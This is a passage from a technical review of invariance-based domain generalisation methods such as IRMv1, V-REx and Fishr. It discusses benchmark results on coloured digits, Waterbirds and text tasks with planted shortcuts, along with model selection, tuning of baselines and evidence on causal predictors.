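| ERM | 17 | 53 | 68 | 70 |
| V-REx | 55 | 48 | 68 | 81 |
| IRMv1 | 60 | 48 | 70 | 79 |
| Fishr | 65 | 47 | 69 | 81 |
| Group optimisation | 31 | 80 | 68 | 82 |

The methods receive different information. ERM uses no environment labels. V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr use environment labels that identify the training set each digit came from and the background of each bird image. Group optimisation also uses the class label to form its groups, so on Waterbirds it trains on exactly the four groups that determine the score.

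On the digits, all three invariance methods beat ERM by a wide margin, but their order is less certain. Ramé and colleagues found V-REx slightly ahead of IRM, whereas here it is five points behind. Once the pairs have removed most of the colour information from the features, V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr are within about two points of each other. This suggests that their earlier differences came mainly from how well each method removed colour in practice.

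On Waterbirds, the same three methods do worse than ERM, probably in large part because of the choice of environments. The background defines the environment and is also visible in the picture, so the best prediction from the whole picture is the same function in both environments. A classifier can rely on the background and still satisfy IRM's original condition. Only 1.6% of the training birds on land backgrounds are waterbirds, compared with 85% on water backgrounds. Unless the species is always clear from the bird alone, the probability that a bird with a given appearance is a waterbird differs between environments, so IRM's condition excludes the predictor that ignores the background.

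The scores with pairs fit this explanation. After the pairs have removed much of the background information, a classifier can no longer easily identify the environment, and V-REx, IRMv1 and Fishr do nine to eleven points better than ERM. The same penalties thus hurt or help depending on whether the features reveal the environment.

### Shortcuts in text

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compares IRMv1 with ERM on three text classification tasks, using a fixed language model and a trainable linear classifier. The tasks were judging whether a book review was helpful, identifying the topic of a news article, and telling thrillers from romances by their plots.

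They created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted a marker word, such as "moon" or "sun", throughout the text depending on the label. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and the marker. In the third, they selected texts so that a feature such as length correlated with the label. The shortcut was stronger in one of the two training environments than in the other, and it was reversed in the test environment. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with ERM first and IRMv1 second.

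| Source of the shortcut | Reviews | News | Plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 12 / 67 | 42 / 80 | 15 / 73 |
| A hidden variable | 50 / 64 | 24 / 70 | 62 / 69 |
| Selection of texts | 54 / 72 | 76 / 84 | 21 / 70 |

IRMv1 is ahead in all nine cases, but it scores 2 to 12 points lower on data that resemble the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the training environments. Even a small difference was often enough for IRMv1 to start dropping the shortcut, and larger differences generally helped more, as we would expect from the uniqueness requirement.

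The row for the hidden variable deserves less trust than the others. In the paper's search over penalty strengths, ERM beats IRMv1 in every setting with this kind of shortcut. For example, with 20% label noise on the news task, ERM scores 81% and IRMv1 77% in the search, but 24% and 70% in the main results.

The search also reproduces a pattern from the two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues, where a stronger penalty increased reliance on colour when shape was the more reliable signal. News topics are easy to recognise from the text. ERM scored 81% on this task when there was no label noise and the label determined the marker. IRMv1 also scored 81% at λ = 75, but its score fell to 73% at λ = 100 and 68% at λ = 125. This is only one setting, but it suggests that a stronger penalty does not always reduce reliance on shortcuts.

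Grunenwald and colleagues kept the class proportions the same in all environments. They point out that IRM has a structural problem if these proportions change and the label causes the text, as in the earlier example of clinics with different shares of ill patients. The success on film plots therefore depends on class proportions staying the same across environments, which may not hold in real data.

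Two further tests used more realistic shortcuts. In short biographies, gender matched the stereotype of the profession in 99% of cases in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test data reversed the association. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43% with ERM to 79% with IRMv1. For attorneys and paralegals it rose from 8% to 47%, still below chance.

The other test inserted actors' names into film reviews, with one name usually appearing in positive reviews and another in negative ones. IRMv1 with λ = 100 was more accurate than ERM when the name was misleading (67% against 57%), but less accurate on unaltered reviews (72% against 76%). A weaker penalty of λ = 10 gave slightly better accuracy than ERM over all the test reviews, but removed much less of the dependence on names.

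### Tuning and the choice of the final model

Analysts usually choose the penalty strength, learning rate and stopping point for training by comparing accuracy on validation data. If the validation data resemble the training data, this comparison favours predictors that use the shortcut.

On the coloured digits, a predictor based on colour is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, while a predictor that reads the digits perfectly is right 75% of the time in both. Choosing the model with the highest worst-case accuracy on these two environments would therefore select the colour predictor. Bai and colleagues add a third validation environment, in which colour is right only 70% of the time, which reverses the choice. Their scores thus depend partly on validation data from outside the training environments, although the shift in that data is much milder than in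 the test environment.

Another experiment measured the effect of the selection rule on pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. All the methods used the same training pictures, and the validation set contained equal numbers from eight groups. One rule selected the model with the best accuracy in the worst group, while the other selected the model with the best average accuracy, with groups weighted by their share of the training data. A method that penalises different predictions for paired pictures reached 68% accuracy in the worst test group under the first rule and 30% under the second. The second rule usually picked the weakest penalty available, because stronger penalties reduced accuracy in the groups that make up most of the training data.

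The baseline, ERM, also needs tuning. In the same experiment under the second rule, changing only ERM's learning rate and weight decay raised its accuracy in the worst group from 15% to 27%. A new method can appear to beat ERM by several points only because its designers tuned it more carefully than they tuned ERM.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of seven image datasets with a common procedure for training and tuning every method. No method beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one percentage point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for selecting the final model. On the coloured digits, IRM and V-REx had a clear advantage when the final model was selected using data from the test environment, but almost none when it was selected using held-out data from the training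 environments.

Later results have mostly been similar, including Fishr's very small advantage over ERM outside the coloured digits. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM also showed no consistent advantage on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. They also describe a 2021 study on predicting whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text, but did better when the experimenters built environments that differed in the strength of a known bias. Shortcuts may not vary enough across natural groupings for IRM to detect them.

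These results provide little evidence about whether an identification theorem is correct. A low score can mean that the causal predictor violates the condition, that other predictors also satisfy it, or that the selection rule gave too weak a penalty. A high score on reversed colours shows that a classifier does not rely much on colour, but it does not show that the classifier is the predictor in the theorem, because accuracy ignores errors in scale.

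Simulations can separate some of these explanations. If a method approaches the causal parameter as the sample grows, the problem was sampling error. If it converges to a different predictor, either the condition does not identify the causal predictor or the penalty is too weak, and raising the penalty along with the sample size can show which. Image benchmarks rarely allow this check because nobody knows the correct weights.

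### When dropping a spurious feature does not pay

Even a method that identified the causes perfectly might not perform best on a benchmark. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) examined 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. They used background knowledge to decide which features caused the outcome, then compared models that used only those features with models that used all the features.

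Models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to the causal features, both in the training domains and in new ones. Their accuracy also dropped no more from the training domains to the new ones. Methods designed to exploit causal invariance did no better than ordinary models restricted to the causal features.

This is strong evidence against choosing causal features by default for tabular data of this kind. It is weaker evidence against the invariance conditions, because Nastl and Hardt chose the causes by judgement and some real causes were probably missing from the data. A non-causal feature can then serve as a proxy for an unobserved cause, as in the model of Zuo and Wang. The shifts between real domains may also be too small for the causal predictor's worst-case advantage to matter.

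Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) criticise the benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many popular benchmarks, the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data also have the highest accuracy on the new environment. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that this pattern should not appear if relying on spurious features lowers accuracy in the new environment. Removing these features cannot improve a method's score on such benchmarks, so ERM's success on them does not show that removing the features is useless.

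In an exact example from *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026), a classifier sees a stable feature that matches the label 77.5% of the time and a shortcut that matches it 90% of the time in training. Given enough data, logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. In a test environment where the shortcut matches the label 35% of the time, the classifier's error is 65%, compared with 22.5% when predicting from the stable feature alone. In another environment, where the shortcut matches the label 85% of the time, the same classifier's error is 15%.

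The learned rule is identical in both cases. The shortcut is worse than the stable feature only where it matches the label less than 77.5% of the time, so one test environment cannot show how much a method relies on the shortcut. For the coloured digits, the threshold is 75%, and in the usual test colour matches the label 10% of the time. Reporting accuracy over the whole range of match rates would show where a method that ignores colour starts to beat ERM, and how much accuracy it loses at higher match rates.
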